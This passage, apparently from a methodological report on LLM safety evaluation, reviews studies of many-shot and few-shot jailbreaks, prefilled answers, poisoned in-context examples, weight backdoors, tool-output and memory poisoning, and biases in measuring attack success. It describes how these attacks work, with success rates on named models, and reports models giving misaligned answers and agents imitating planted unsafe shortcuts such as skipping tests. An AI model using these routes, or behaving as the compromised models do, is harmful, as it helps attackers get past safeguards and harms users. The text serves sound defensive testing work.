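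Small differences in the table are weak evidence of a real effect, because with 50 requests the margin of error can reach 14 percentage points either way. Shuffling the examples five times hardly reduces that margin, since the requests stay the same.

### The number of examples at a fixed length

Kim and colleagues also filled the 128,000 tokens with 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. The attack succeeded less often as the examples became shorter and more numerous, falling from 92% to 87% to 64% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 85% to 80% on Llama-3.1-70B. When the number of examples was held at 128, the attack on the Qwen model succeeded 92% of the time with examples of about 1,000 tokens each and 4% of the time with examples of about 250 tokens.

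This comparison is the best evidence for the length explanation, because a model that learned only from how often the assistant complied should respond to the number of compliant answers. But the amount of harmful text grew with the total length, and a long harmful answer may teach the model more than a short one. The comparison therefore shows that the number of compliant answers is a poor measure of the attack's strength, but not that harmless text would have the same effect.

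### A curve with three phases

The success rate rose, fell and rose again as the number of harmful examples grew. On Llama-3.1-70B, it jumped from 3% with no examples to 47% with one and 49% with two, fell to 4% with eight, stayed below 5% up to 256, and then reached 85% with 512. Kim and colleagues describe a rebound near the longest prompts and see the earlier decline as a sign that the attack involves more than in-context learning. A power law could not produce this shape because it only falls or levels off.

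The instruction at the start of the prompt probably explains the first two phases. In these tests, it told the model to play an AI whose ethical limits had been switched off, which is itself a jailbreak. Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 36% of the requests after this instruction alone. One or two exchanges may make the role more convincing, while a longer series moves the instruction further from the request and weakens its effect. The examples disrupted a harsher jailbreak instruction even more clearly. Qwen2.5-7B complied 97% of the time with no examples and never with 64 harmful ones.

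Under a neutral instruction to be a helpful chatbot, none of the six models exceeded 10% with up to 256 harmful examples. At 512 examples, Qwen2.5-7B rose to 92%, Llama-3.1-70B to 78% and Qwen2.5-14B to 22%, but Qwen2.5-72B reached 4% and the two smaller Llama models stayed at zero.

The rebound therefore does not depend on the role-setting instruction, but its cause is unclear. Kim and colleagues tested the neutral instruction only with harmful examples, so they had no filler to compare them with. The rebound also came at the edge of these models' usable context, where many models do worse in general. The judge may have inflated it too, since its instructions suggested that any reply agreeing to the request was probably harmful. A model that agreed and then produced nonsense might have counted as a success.

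### How safety training can reverse the result

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave more harmful answers after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as pattern learning predicts. The instruction-tuned version did the opposite, and its rate of harmful answers never exceeded 10% with the standard set of harmful examples but reached 22% with harmless ones.

Kim and colleagues note that Meta had reported fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to make it more resistant to many-shot attacks. If that training taught the model to treat a series of harmful exchanges as a sign of an attack, harmful examples would make it more likely to refuse, even though they also show an assistant complying. Harmless filler would not trigger this resistance. The poor performance of harmful examples on this model may therefore be a result of Meta's training, and it is weak evidence that pattern learning plays no part in many-shot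 attacks.

### Why the founding study points the other way

The 2024 study by Anil and colleagues at Anthropic also provides a rough control for length, because it compared narrow examples with varied ones. If long prompts alone weakened the model's refusals, examples only about discrimination should have been roughly as effective on requests about deception as a similar number of varied examples, but they were less effective.

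The two studies differ in several ways that could account for the disagreement:

| | Anil and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Claude 2.0, with four others | Mainly Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 |
| Measure | Log-probability and success rate | Almost entirely success rate |
| Source of harmful examples | A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse | Mostly public datasets |
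| Opening instruction | None in the standard attack | Role-setting in most experiments |

The choice of measure explains only part of the apparent effect of adding examples. Kim and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily as the context grew, while the attack's success rate stayed near zero. They consider log-probability an unreliable measure of attack success because text generally becomes easier to predict with more context. Examples can also teach a model the style of a harmful answer without making it more willing to give one. But success rates also rose in Anil and colleagues' tests with yes-or-no questions, where style hardly matters.

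The source of the examples may matter more than the variety of their topics. Unlike the founding study, Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics. They suggest that the effect may depend on harmful content the model has not seen before. Developers could well have used the public datasets in safety training. A model might then recognise those examples and respond as trained, whereas newly written ones would evade its safety training. Neither study tested both sources on the same model.

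### Mixing harmful and harmless examples

Dai and Patel (2026) ran a more direct test in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*. They placed 4 to 128 examples in the earlier turns of a conversation and varied the share of harmful ones from none to all. The assistant complied in every example. If the models learned only that the assistant complies, or reacted only to the length of the conversation, the mix should have made no difference.

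The mix of examples greatly affected Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, which generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. GPT-OSS-20B mostly kept refusing, although the mix detectably affected it in the longer prompts. Dai and Patel used 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random selections of examples, so these results are much more precise than those from 50 requests.

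They then kept the number of harmful examples, H, at 8, 16 or 32 and added different numbers of harmless ones, B. The regression was

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)

A positive β₂ would mean that adding harmless examples makes compliance with a harmful request more likely. β₂ was −0.18 for Llama, −0.20 for Gemma, close to zero for OLMo, and +0.03 for GPT-OSS. With natural logarithms, lengthening a prompt that succeeds half the time by adding 31 harmless examples would lower its success rate to about 35% on Llama and 33% on Gemma. The harmless examples came first, so they did not separate the harmful ones from the final request.

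Both teams tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B but reached opposite conclusions about harmless examples. The role-setting instruction is a likely reason, though the examples and requests also differed. Dai and Patel generated their answers with a version of GPT-OSS-20B whose refusals had been removed, so the harmful answers were probably new to the models.

Training affected the result here too. An OLMo version fine-tuned only on example answers complied with more harmful requests when the prompt contained more harmless examples. Further training on preferences between better and worse answers removed the effect.

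Dai and Patel also found that some models copied a fixed opening phrase from the examples even when refusing to comply. This supports Kim and colleagues' warning about log-probability, since a model can learn the form of an answer without complying.

Their study has limits as a test of length. They cut each example to 2,000 characters, so even 128 examples totaled at most about 75,000 tokens, well short of the point where Kim and colleagues saw the rebound. They also counted any reply other than a refusal as compliance, even if it was useless.

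Results from shorter prompts also suggest that content matters. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* found that attacks succeeded more often as the share of harmful examples rose. It also found that doubling the number of harmful examples from four to eight raised the success rate in every model tested, in one case from 52% to 64% for text-only attacks. Four extra examples add too little text for length to be a likely cause.

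### Long harmless text on its own

A long prompt can weaken safety behaviour even when it contains no examples to imitate. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) placed each of 80 harmful requests from HarmBench before a long, harmless text on a related subject. The attack success rate rose from 24% to 59% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 24% to 43% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

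However, besides length, the effect depended on the relevance of the context and the position of the request. Random web code had much less effect than text of the same length on a related subject. Shah and colleagues suggest that related text draws the model's attention away from the request. In prompts with 20,000 tokens of context, the attack worked best with the request at the beginning and much less well with it at the end. A many-shot prompt has its request at the end, so this result is a poor explanation of why many-shot attacks succeed.

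The study also shows why a tester should count refusals and harmful answers separately. On Mistral-7B, longer text made refusals rarer, but the success rate fell from 58% to 55% because the model became worse at carrying out the requests. For comparison, a many-shot attack succeeded only 13% of the time on Mistral-7B but 50% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where it did much better than the harmless text.

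Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found that padding a prompt can raise or lower an AI agent's refusal rate. They gave agents harmful multi-step tasks that required software tools and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens. When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to roughly 40% in the paper's detailed results, though its summary gives 10%. GPT-5 refused nearly as often as before.

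Scores on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40% for GPT-4.1-nano and to zero for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that no longer refuses but can't do the task has failed in a different way from one that was successfully jailbroken.

Newer models usually still avoid fully answering explicit harmful requests in long prompts. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, hid 100 harmful requests in harmless text and tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, the models avoided fully answering 100% of the requests with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash was the main exception, falling to 55%. When a model had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments, the averages were only 52% to 60% without added text and 40% to 45% with 64,000 tokens. Splitting up the request caused most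 of that drop, and the added text made it worse.

The effects of relevance and length are easy to confuse in such tests. *LongSafety* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 models became less safe as the context grew, while the content seemed to matter more for other models. But its shorter contexts kept the paragraphs most relevant to the harmful subject, so the test changed both length and relevance. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) proposes that length could have an effect because a long stretch of harmless reasoning dilutes the internal signal that leads to a refusal.

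### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies varies length, the number of harmful examples and the type of filler independently under a neutral instruction. A suitable experiment could use newly written harmful examples of about 100 tokens each. For a model with a 128,000-token window, the prompts could contain 0, 8, 32 or 128 of these examples and total 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 115,000 tokens. The rest of each prompt would be harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose or meaningless text. This gives 48 conditions, all ending with the harmful request. The longest prompts fill about 90% of the window, and tests closer to the limit should be analysed separately.

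The experiment should also control for position, because Dai and Patel found that later examples had more influence. Half the prompts should place the filler before the harmful examples and half should place it after.

With 400 requests per condition, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The tester should choose the requests without checking which ones these models refuse, since that could bias the rates. Because the request comes last, several requests can share the same long text, which the model processes only once. Each group of requests should get a new selection of examples, so that one unusual set doesn't affect the whole condition.

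The tester should record refusals and harmful answers separately and, where possible, the log-probabilities of a compliant opening and a refusal. The difference between these log-probabilities is more informative than either alone, because a general improvement in prediction would raise both. Testing several wordings of each would make the result depend less on style. Asking ordinary questions at the same prompt lengths would show whether the model still works properly.

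The main test should compare instruction-tuned models with their base versions. A smaller version of the test should add the role-setting instruction, and another should use harmful examples from public datasets. If filler works only with the role-setting instruction, that would explain much of the conflict between the studies.

For each type of filler, the tester could fit an extended version of Dai and Patel's regression, with L as the total length in tokens:

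log odds of a harmful answer = b₀ + b₁ log(H + 1) + b₂ log(L/16,000) + b₃ log(H + 1) log(L/16,000)

Here b₁ is the effect of harmful examples in the shortest prompts, and b₂ is the effect of length when there are no harmful examples. If only the planted pattern matters, b₁ will be positive and the other two coefficients close to zero; if only length matters, b₂ will be positive and the other two close to zero. A positive b₃ would mean that harmful examples have more effect in longer prompts. Both explanations would then be partly right, and no single figure could divide the attack's success between them.

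## Testing other ways of planting a pattern

A many-shot attack needs a long prompt and an attacker who can write the assistant's earlier replies. Other attacks plant a pattern with a few examples, through the model's own replies, or in material that an application collects automatically. To test these routes, an evaluator needs to know what pattern the attacker plants, who controls the part of the prompt that contains it, and how strongly particular models responded.

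### A handful of harmful examples

The short version of the attack came first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, placed between 1 and 20 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before a new harmful request. The attacker writes the whole prompt, and the planted regularity is that the assistant complies. These are the success rates on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests:

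| Harmful examples | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | did not fit | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | did not fit | did not fit | did not fit | 81% |

GPT-4's rate rose from 1% with five examples to 46% with ten, so a tester who stopped at five would have concluded that the model was almost immune.

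The AdvBench rates may be somewhat inflated, because the examples also came from AdvBench and some probably resembled the test requests. On HarmBench, GPT-4's rate rose from 11% with no examples to 65% with 20, and Vicuna's rose from 19% to 62% with 15.

All four models are old, and Kim and colleagues' results under a neutral instruction showed that later models can be much harder to attack this way.

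### Follow-up questions after a harmful answer

In an ordinary chat, the attacker controls only the user's messages, so any record of compliance has to come from the model's own replies. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, tested whether one successful jailbreak makes a model more likely to comply with the next request. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet and 14 open models, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, by using four existing attacks on a first request and then asking a plain follow-up question.

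When the follow-up asked for more about the first answer, the average success rate across models was between 53% and 65%, depending on the attack. Claude 3 Sonnet's rates were between 10% and 18%. But the researchers asked these questions only after the first attack had succeeded, so the figures leave out every request that the model had refused. A model that has just explained something harmful would probably add a detail even if its earlier reply had not made it more likely to comply.

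Unrelated follow-up requests are a better test of build-up, and they provide only weak evidence for it. The researchers asked these whether or not the first attack had worked, and the average answer rates were between 20% and 29%, but many of these models answer some harmful requests without any attack. After three of the four attacks, Vicuna-7B answered 16% to 18% of the unrelated HarmBench requests, while Wei and colleagues measured 19% on HarmBench with no attack. For Llama 2 7B, the rates were 2% to 4% after an attack and 3% without one. The comparison is rough because the studies' settings may differ, but it gives no sign that an earlier jailbreak helped.

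The exception is an attack called AutoDAN, after which Vicuna-7B answered 37% of the unrelated requests. AutoDAN starts from hand-written jailbreak prompts, and that text stays in the conversation, so it could influence the second answer directly even if the model's first reply had no effect.

Yang, Xiao and colleagues also report that the attack success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 4% on the second turn to 78% on the third. The 78% figure appears to cover only conversations in which the second answer was already harmful. If so, most of the increase could come from dropping the conversations where the model refused.

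To measure build-up itself, a tester can send the same final request in a new conversation, after several compliant replies, and after the same user messages with refusals in place of those replies. Sinha and colleagues used this method for planted mistakes. The tester needs an API that allows editing the assistant's turns, but an attacker would not.

Other multi-turn attacks split a harmful request into several less obviously harmful questions. The judge should assess the answers together, because each may look harmless alone.

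### Narrow examples that change unrelated answers

Most tests of planted examples end with a harmful request, so they would miss a model that starts giving bad answers to harmless questions. Researchers first saw this in fine-tuned models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that bad examples in a prompt can also cause it, without changing the model's weights. They attribute it to a conflict between safety and following the context.

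Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the harmful text alone is responsible for misaligned answers. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice about either finance or extreme sports, then asked it one of 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each answer was coherent and misaligned.

When the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, 30.6% of Gemini's new answers were misaligned after the financial advice and 32.3% after the sports advice. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. The bad advice therefore changed Gemini's behaviour only when it looked like the assistant's own.

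Other models reacted much less. The next table also includes examples in which the assistant states false beliefs:

| Model | After bad financial advice | After false beliefs | Answers behind each rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6% | 17.2% | 640 and 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 32 |
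| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0% | 32 |

Even with no misaligned answers out of 32, the true rate could be around 10%, which is close to Grok's.

More examples did not make the effect stronger. These are the rates among Gemini's coherent answers:

| Examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad financial advice | 41% | 40% | 40% | 27% | 9% | 14% | 8% |
| False beliefs | 3% | 16% | 14% | 17% | 16% | 9% | 13% |

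Liu and colleagues report that Gemini refused more often as the series of bad financial advice grew. They used only one set of examples, so the increase could also come from the particular examples added or the length of the prompt. Still, a tester who used only very long prompts, as in a many-shot attack, could miss most of the effect. Open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference between the two presentations with up to 128 examples.

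Results from fine-tuned models are a poor substitute for this test. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models misbehaved more on questions that resembled their training data, but models prompted with an evil persona showed no such trend. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as code instead of advice, cut the misalignment by about half on average.

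A lesson from fine-tuning may still apply to planted examples. *Conditional misalignment* describes fine-tuned models that seemed safe in standard evaluations but misbehaved when questions contained cues from the training data. Anyone testing planted examples should therefore ask some of the unrelated questions in the same format as the examples.

### Tone, personas and unfinished answers

Earlier text can also prime a model without containing examples. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a description of a reckless persona made 69% of Gemini's answers misaligned in the finance version and 42% in the sports version. With a description of a safe persona, no answers were misaligned. Anyone who writes the system prompt or the early part of a conversation can prime a model this way.

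On its own, a record of an assistant giving bad financial advice led to misaligned answers only 3.9% of the time. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate to 52%. The same instruction had no effect when it followed safe advice of equal length.

These large effects are not good evidence of pattern completion. A user who tells a model to continue a series of reckless answers is asking for another reckless answer, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would explain the result. The original comparison is more informative because its prompt contained only the examples and a place for the next answer.

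An unfinished answer is a more direct cue. Some APIs let a developer write the beginning of the assistant's reply, which the model then continues. If that beginning agrees to a harmful request, a refusal is no longer the natural continuation.

GCG, one of the attacks that Yang, Xiao and colleagues used on first requests, provides indirect evidence for this. It searches for extra text that makes an agreeing opening more likely, and doesn't target the rest of the answer. Yet it succeeded 59% of the time on average across five open models, according to HarmBench results that Wei and colleagues reprint. The extra text may have other effects, so a tester should supply the opening directly and compare the results with and without it. The judge has to read the whole answer, not just the opening.

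### Poisoned examples and backdoors

Many applications add worked examples to a prompt before the model receives it, often by retrieving the examples most similar to the user's request from a database. The user may never see them. Anyone who can write to that database can plant a pattern, including a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears.

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, planted a pattern in text classification tasks. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appeared with the same label. Every label was correct, so a reviewer would have found no mistake. On the OPT family of open models, the trigger produced the attacker's label 95.0% of the time on average. Accuracy without the trigger barely changed.

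*ICLShield* (2025) found that OPT-1.3B gave much the same probabilities when shown poisoned examples as when given written instructions stating both the real task and the trigger rule. The model seems to have learned both from the examples, in which case it would still pass an ordinary accuracy test.

The 95% figure depends on Zhao and colleagues' assumption that the attacker controls the entire deployment, including the examples and the format of the prompt. Someone with that much control could change the application's output directly. An attacker who can only add a few records to a large store also needs the application to retrieve them, and in one version of the attack, the user's input must contain the trigger.

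A trigger may also affect the answer by itself. For instance, a sentence about films could make a review sound more negative. To separate this from the planted pattern, a tester needs four conditions, with and without the trigger in the input, and with poisoned and clean examples:

planted effect = (P₁₁ − P₁₀) − (P₀₁ − P₀₀)

Here P is the rate at which the model outputs the attacker's label. The first subscript is 1 if the examples are poisoned, and the second is 1 if the input contains the trigger. If the four rates, in the order of the formula, are 95%, 10%, 30% and 8%, the planted effect is 85 − 22 = 63 percentage points, although the raw success rate is 95%.

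Some backdoors that concern in-context learning are in the model's weights rather than the prompt. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, trained such backdoors into open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. The attacker in this case is whoever supplies the model. In the largest model, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with each of 12 sentiment-classification prompts not used in training. Prompts that made the models more accurate also tended to make the backdoor more reliable, so a tester should use the application's real prompt rather than a rough draft.

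Putting the trigger into examples that had their correct labels instead of the attacker's label weakened this backdoor, especially in the smaller models. This requires knowing the trigger. A tester who doesn't know it can remove all the examples and see whether the suspicious behaviour remains. If it does, the examples are not the only cause.

### Tool output and retrieved passages

An agent is a model that uses software tools, for example to read email or search the web. An attacker who controls a web page or message the agent reads can put text into its prompt without access to the agent itself.

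Liu and colleagues compared this route with planted assistant replies. They placed the same bad advice either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a tool, then told the model to continue the pattern. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

| Model and subject | Assistant's turns | Tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 52% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 46% | 46% |
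| Grok 4.1, finance | 35% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 19% | 2% |

The source of the text apparently makes Grok less likely to imitate it, but mostly does not affect Gemini. Without the instruction to continue, no rate exceeded 5%, so examples in tool output alone had almost no effect in this experiment. An attacker who controls only a tool's output could not add that instruction, because it was in the user's message.

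The judge also missed many misaligned answers. In a sample of 11 answers Gemini gave after the instruction to continue, a human rater marked all 11 as misaligned, but the judge marked only 2, so the true rates for Gemini are probably higher than those in the table.

Retrieved passages gave a similar result. Liu and colleagues built a collection in which half the documents were harmful and asked Gemini questions on the same subjects. When they presented the passages as evidence in the prompt, 1.0% of answers about finance and 2.6% of answers about sports were unsafe. When they instructed the model to follow the passages' behaviour, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%.

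### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Some agents save notes or records of past tasks and retrieve them in later sessions. A planted pattern saved this way can affect tasks that begin long after the attack.

The attack in *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) is the most similar to poisoned examples. It targets an agent built on GPT-4o that looks up similar tasks it completed successfully and imitates them. The attacker plants records describing successes that involved unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping tests. A small number of these records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for ordinary tasks. An agent of this kind also stores its own successes, so each time it copies a shortcut it may create another bad example.

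Srivastava and He assume that the agent runs code it finds in documents and does not track where its records came from. Other attacks require even stronger assumptions. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), earlier studies often gave the attacker direct access to the memory or the agent. One attack through web pages worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents are easier to exploit when they write to memory and retrieve from it more aggressively.

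For a memory attack to succeed, the agent has to save the planted information, find it again for a later task, and act on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates these steps as writing, retrieval and use. A single success rate doesn't show which step stopped a failed attack.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured all three. They added one malicious instruction to one tool result, then let an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks. These are the results for five memory systems after the researchers had tuned the instruction to each system:

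| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% | 67% |

The share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent acts on what it retrieves. For Graphiti, that is 0.31 × 0.30, or about 9%. Graphiti always stored the instruction but rarely retrieved it, so a tester who inspected only the stored data would have rated it the most vulnerable system.

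The last column depends on how many tasks follow the attack, so its figures are comparable only between runs of similar length. If each later task had an independent 5% chance of being affected, 23% of runs with five later tasks would be affected at least once, compared with 64% of runs with twenty.

Ordinary material already in memory can greatly reduce how often an agent retrieves a planted instruction. In runs that mixed several kinds of work, Letta retrieved the instruction in 56% of later tasks when its memory started empty. When its memory started with about 50 past conversations, it retrieved the instruction in 8% of later tasks and never acted on it. With the same history, Memora still had at least one affected task in 45% of runs.

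These tests planted an instruction rather than a series of examples, but the instruction can produce such a series, because an agent that obeys it may save a record of having done so. With the tuned instructions, between 37% and 63% of the retrievals that contained planted material included entries written or altered after the original attack. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several such entries could make the instruction look like an established precedent. A tester could check this by deleting the later entries, keeping the original, and measuring whether the agent obeys less often.

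### Matching routes to tests

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Test that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A few harmful examples | Can write the prompt | Raise the number of examples from 0 to at least 20, and compare with equally many harmless ones |
| Narrow bad examples with broad effects | Can write the prompt or the application's examples | Ask unrelated, harmless questions after 2 to 16 examples, then after the same text presented as documents |
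| A record of compliance built over several turns | Ordinary chat access | Send the same final request in a new conversation, after compliant replies, and after refusals |
| Tone or persona | Can write text before the request | Replace the earlier text with neutral text of the same length |
| Unfinished answer | An API that lets the caller begin the reply | Compare complete answers with and without the opening |
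| Poisoned examples | Can write to the example store, and sometimes to the user's input | Combine poisoned or clean examples with inputs that do or do not contain the trigger |
| Backdoor in the weights | Can train or supply the model | Try suspected triggers with no examples, and compare with a trusted copy of the model |
| Examples in tool output or retrieved passages | Can write a page, message or document that the agent reads | Move the same text between assistant turns and tool output, with and without a request to continue it |
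| Planted memories | The same, if the agent saves what it reads | Measure storage, retrieval and behaviour separately in later sessions, starting with a well-filled memory, and repeat with clean tool output |

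## Checking attack success rates for selection bias

In the basketball data, averaging within short sequences hid an effect and pooling players exaggerated one. Attack studies can go wrong in similar ways, depending on which requests, attempts and answers the researchers count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both studies measure it accurately. Published comparisons often don't meet both conditions.

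### Requests chosen because the model refused them

Suppose a researcher wants to show that an attack makes a model comply with requests it normally refuses. The researcher sends each request once without the attack and keeps only those the model refuses. This selection guarantees a baseline compliance rate of zero, even if the model would comply with some of those requests when asked again.

A request that the model answers 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing this filter. If the researcher then tries ten useless attacks on it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will seem to work. This is an example of regression to the mean. If someone selects cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next result tends to be less extreme.

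The same thing happens with a whole set of requests. If a model always refuses 800 requests and answers another 200 30% of the time, about 940 will pass the filter. On the next attempt, the model will answer about 42 of those, or 4.5%, without any attack. The filter therefore makes the attack's effect look 4.5 percentage points too large. It also removes some of the easiest requests, so the success rate under attack will be lower than on an unfiltered set.

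A model that refuses a harmful request once may not refuse it every time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models 20 times each, at various temperatures. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the judge's label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once. Even at a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% of the labels changed over five runs, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

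The bias can be small. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, also kept only requests that were refused at temperature 0. Raising the temperature to 0.7, the setting used for the attacks, changed the refusal rate for the plain requests by 5 percentage points in one test and 2 in another.

The simplest remedy is to measure the baseline again after filtering, in new runs. It is better to have people choose the requests by content before they are run on any model. Choosing by content also addresses the main reason for filtering, which is that many "harmful" requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found that some asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Without any attack, the models in that comparison had answered 31% to 52% of the set.

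### The filter in the long-context study

Kim and colleagues used a filter of this kind to remove ambiguous requests, which is a sensible aim. They sent candidate requests without examples to several models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, and dropped any request that got an answer. They used the remaining 50 requests in their experiments.

The experiments used a temperature of zero, so an identical prompt would usually have produced another refusal. But every later condition changed the prompt, and new wording can change whether a model refuses a borderline request, just as random sampling can. Some of the low success rates, including those with harmless filler, could therefore come from requests that only just passed the filter.

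The filter is a much less likely cause of the high rates. To reach 85% by regression to the mean alone, most of the 50 requests would have to be ones that the model usually answers, and few such requests would have passed the filter. All the conditions used the same requests, so the filter alone cannot explain why one kind of text worked better than another. The reported rates without examples came from new runs with the role-setting instruction, so the filter did not guarantee that they would be zero. Testing several rewordings of the neutral instruction, with no added text, would show how many of the 50 requests were borderline.

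### Success in one try and in many

An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 5% figure is useful for assessing a single conversation, and the 40% figure for assessing an attacker who can keep trying. But comparing one attack's ten-attempt rate with another's single-attempt rate makes the first attack look up to ten times as effective as it is.

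Chouldechova and colleagues found an extreme case in a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, where the Generation Exploitation attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers to each request and was scored on the most promising one, while GCG was scored on a single answer. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

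They also tested the effect of repetition alone by sending the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, with no jailbreak, and sampling 50 answers to each at a temperature of 2. The judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had scored 88% with about as many tries, although with a different judge. A study that reports the best of many tries should therefore allow the same number of tries for plain requests.

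A tester cannot convert a one-try success rate into a ten-try rate without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. Ten tries raise a 5% rate to about 40% if every request has the same 5% chance on each try, but the rate stays at 5% if the model always answers 5% of the requests and never answers the rest. The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of tries grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one with the lower success rate on a single try had overtaken the other by the 15th try.

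Feng and colleagues estimate the rate for many tries from a smaller number. They assume that the requests' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes for each request. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n tries, then for a larger number N

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^a

where a is one of the two fitted parameters. It is small when many requests have almost no chance of success, and extra tries then help less. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and a is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) develops similar estimates, with confidence intervals, from as few as five tries per task, though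 for AI evaluations in general.

### When the judge makes mistakes

If a judge wrongly marks 4% of refusals as successes, an attack that never works will have a measured success rate of 4%. When the attacker makes ten attempts per request and the judge's mistakes are independent, 34% of requests will have at least one false success.

If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = h × α + f × (1 − α)

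where h is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. With h at 0.90 and f at 0.04, a true rate of 10% appears as 12.6%, while a true rate of 80% appears as 72.8%. This judge exaggerates true rates below about 29% and understates higher ones.

Comparing two models' attack success rates can be misleading even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each model succeed and the judge labels about 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 60%. For the second, it labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, which gives 46%. The measured rates differ by 14 percentage points, although the models are equally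 vulnerable.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for the true rate:

α = (reported rate − f) / (h − f)

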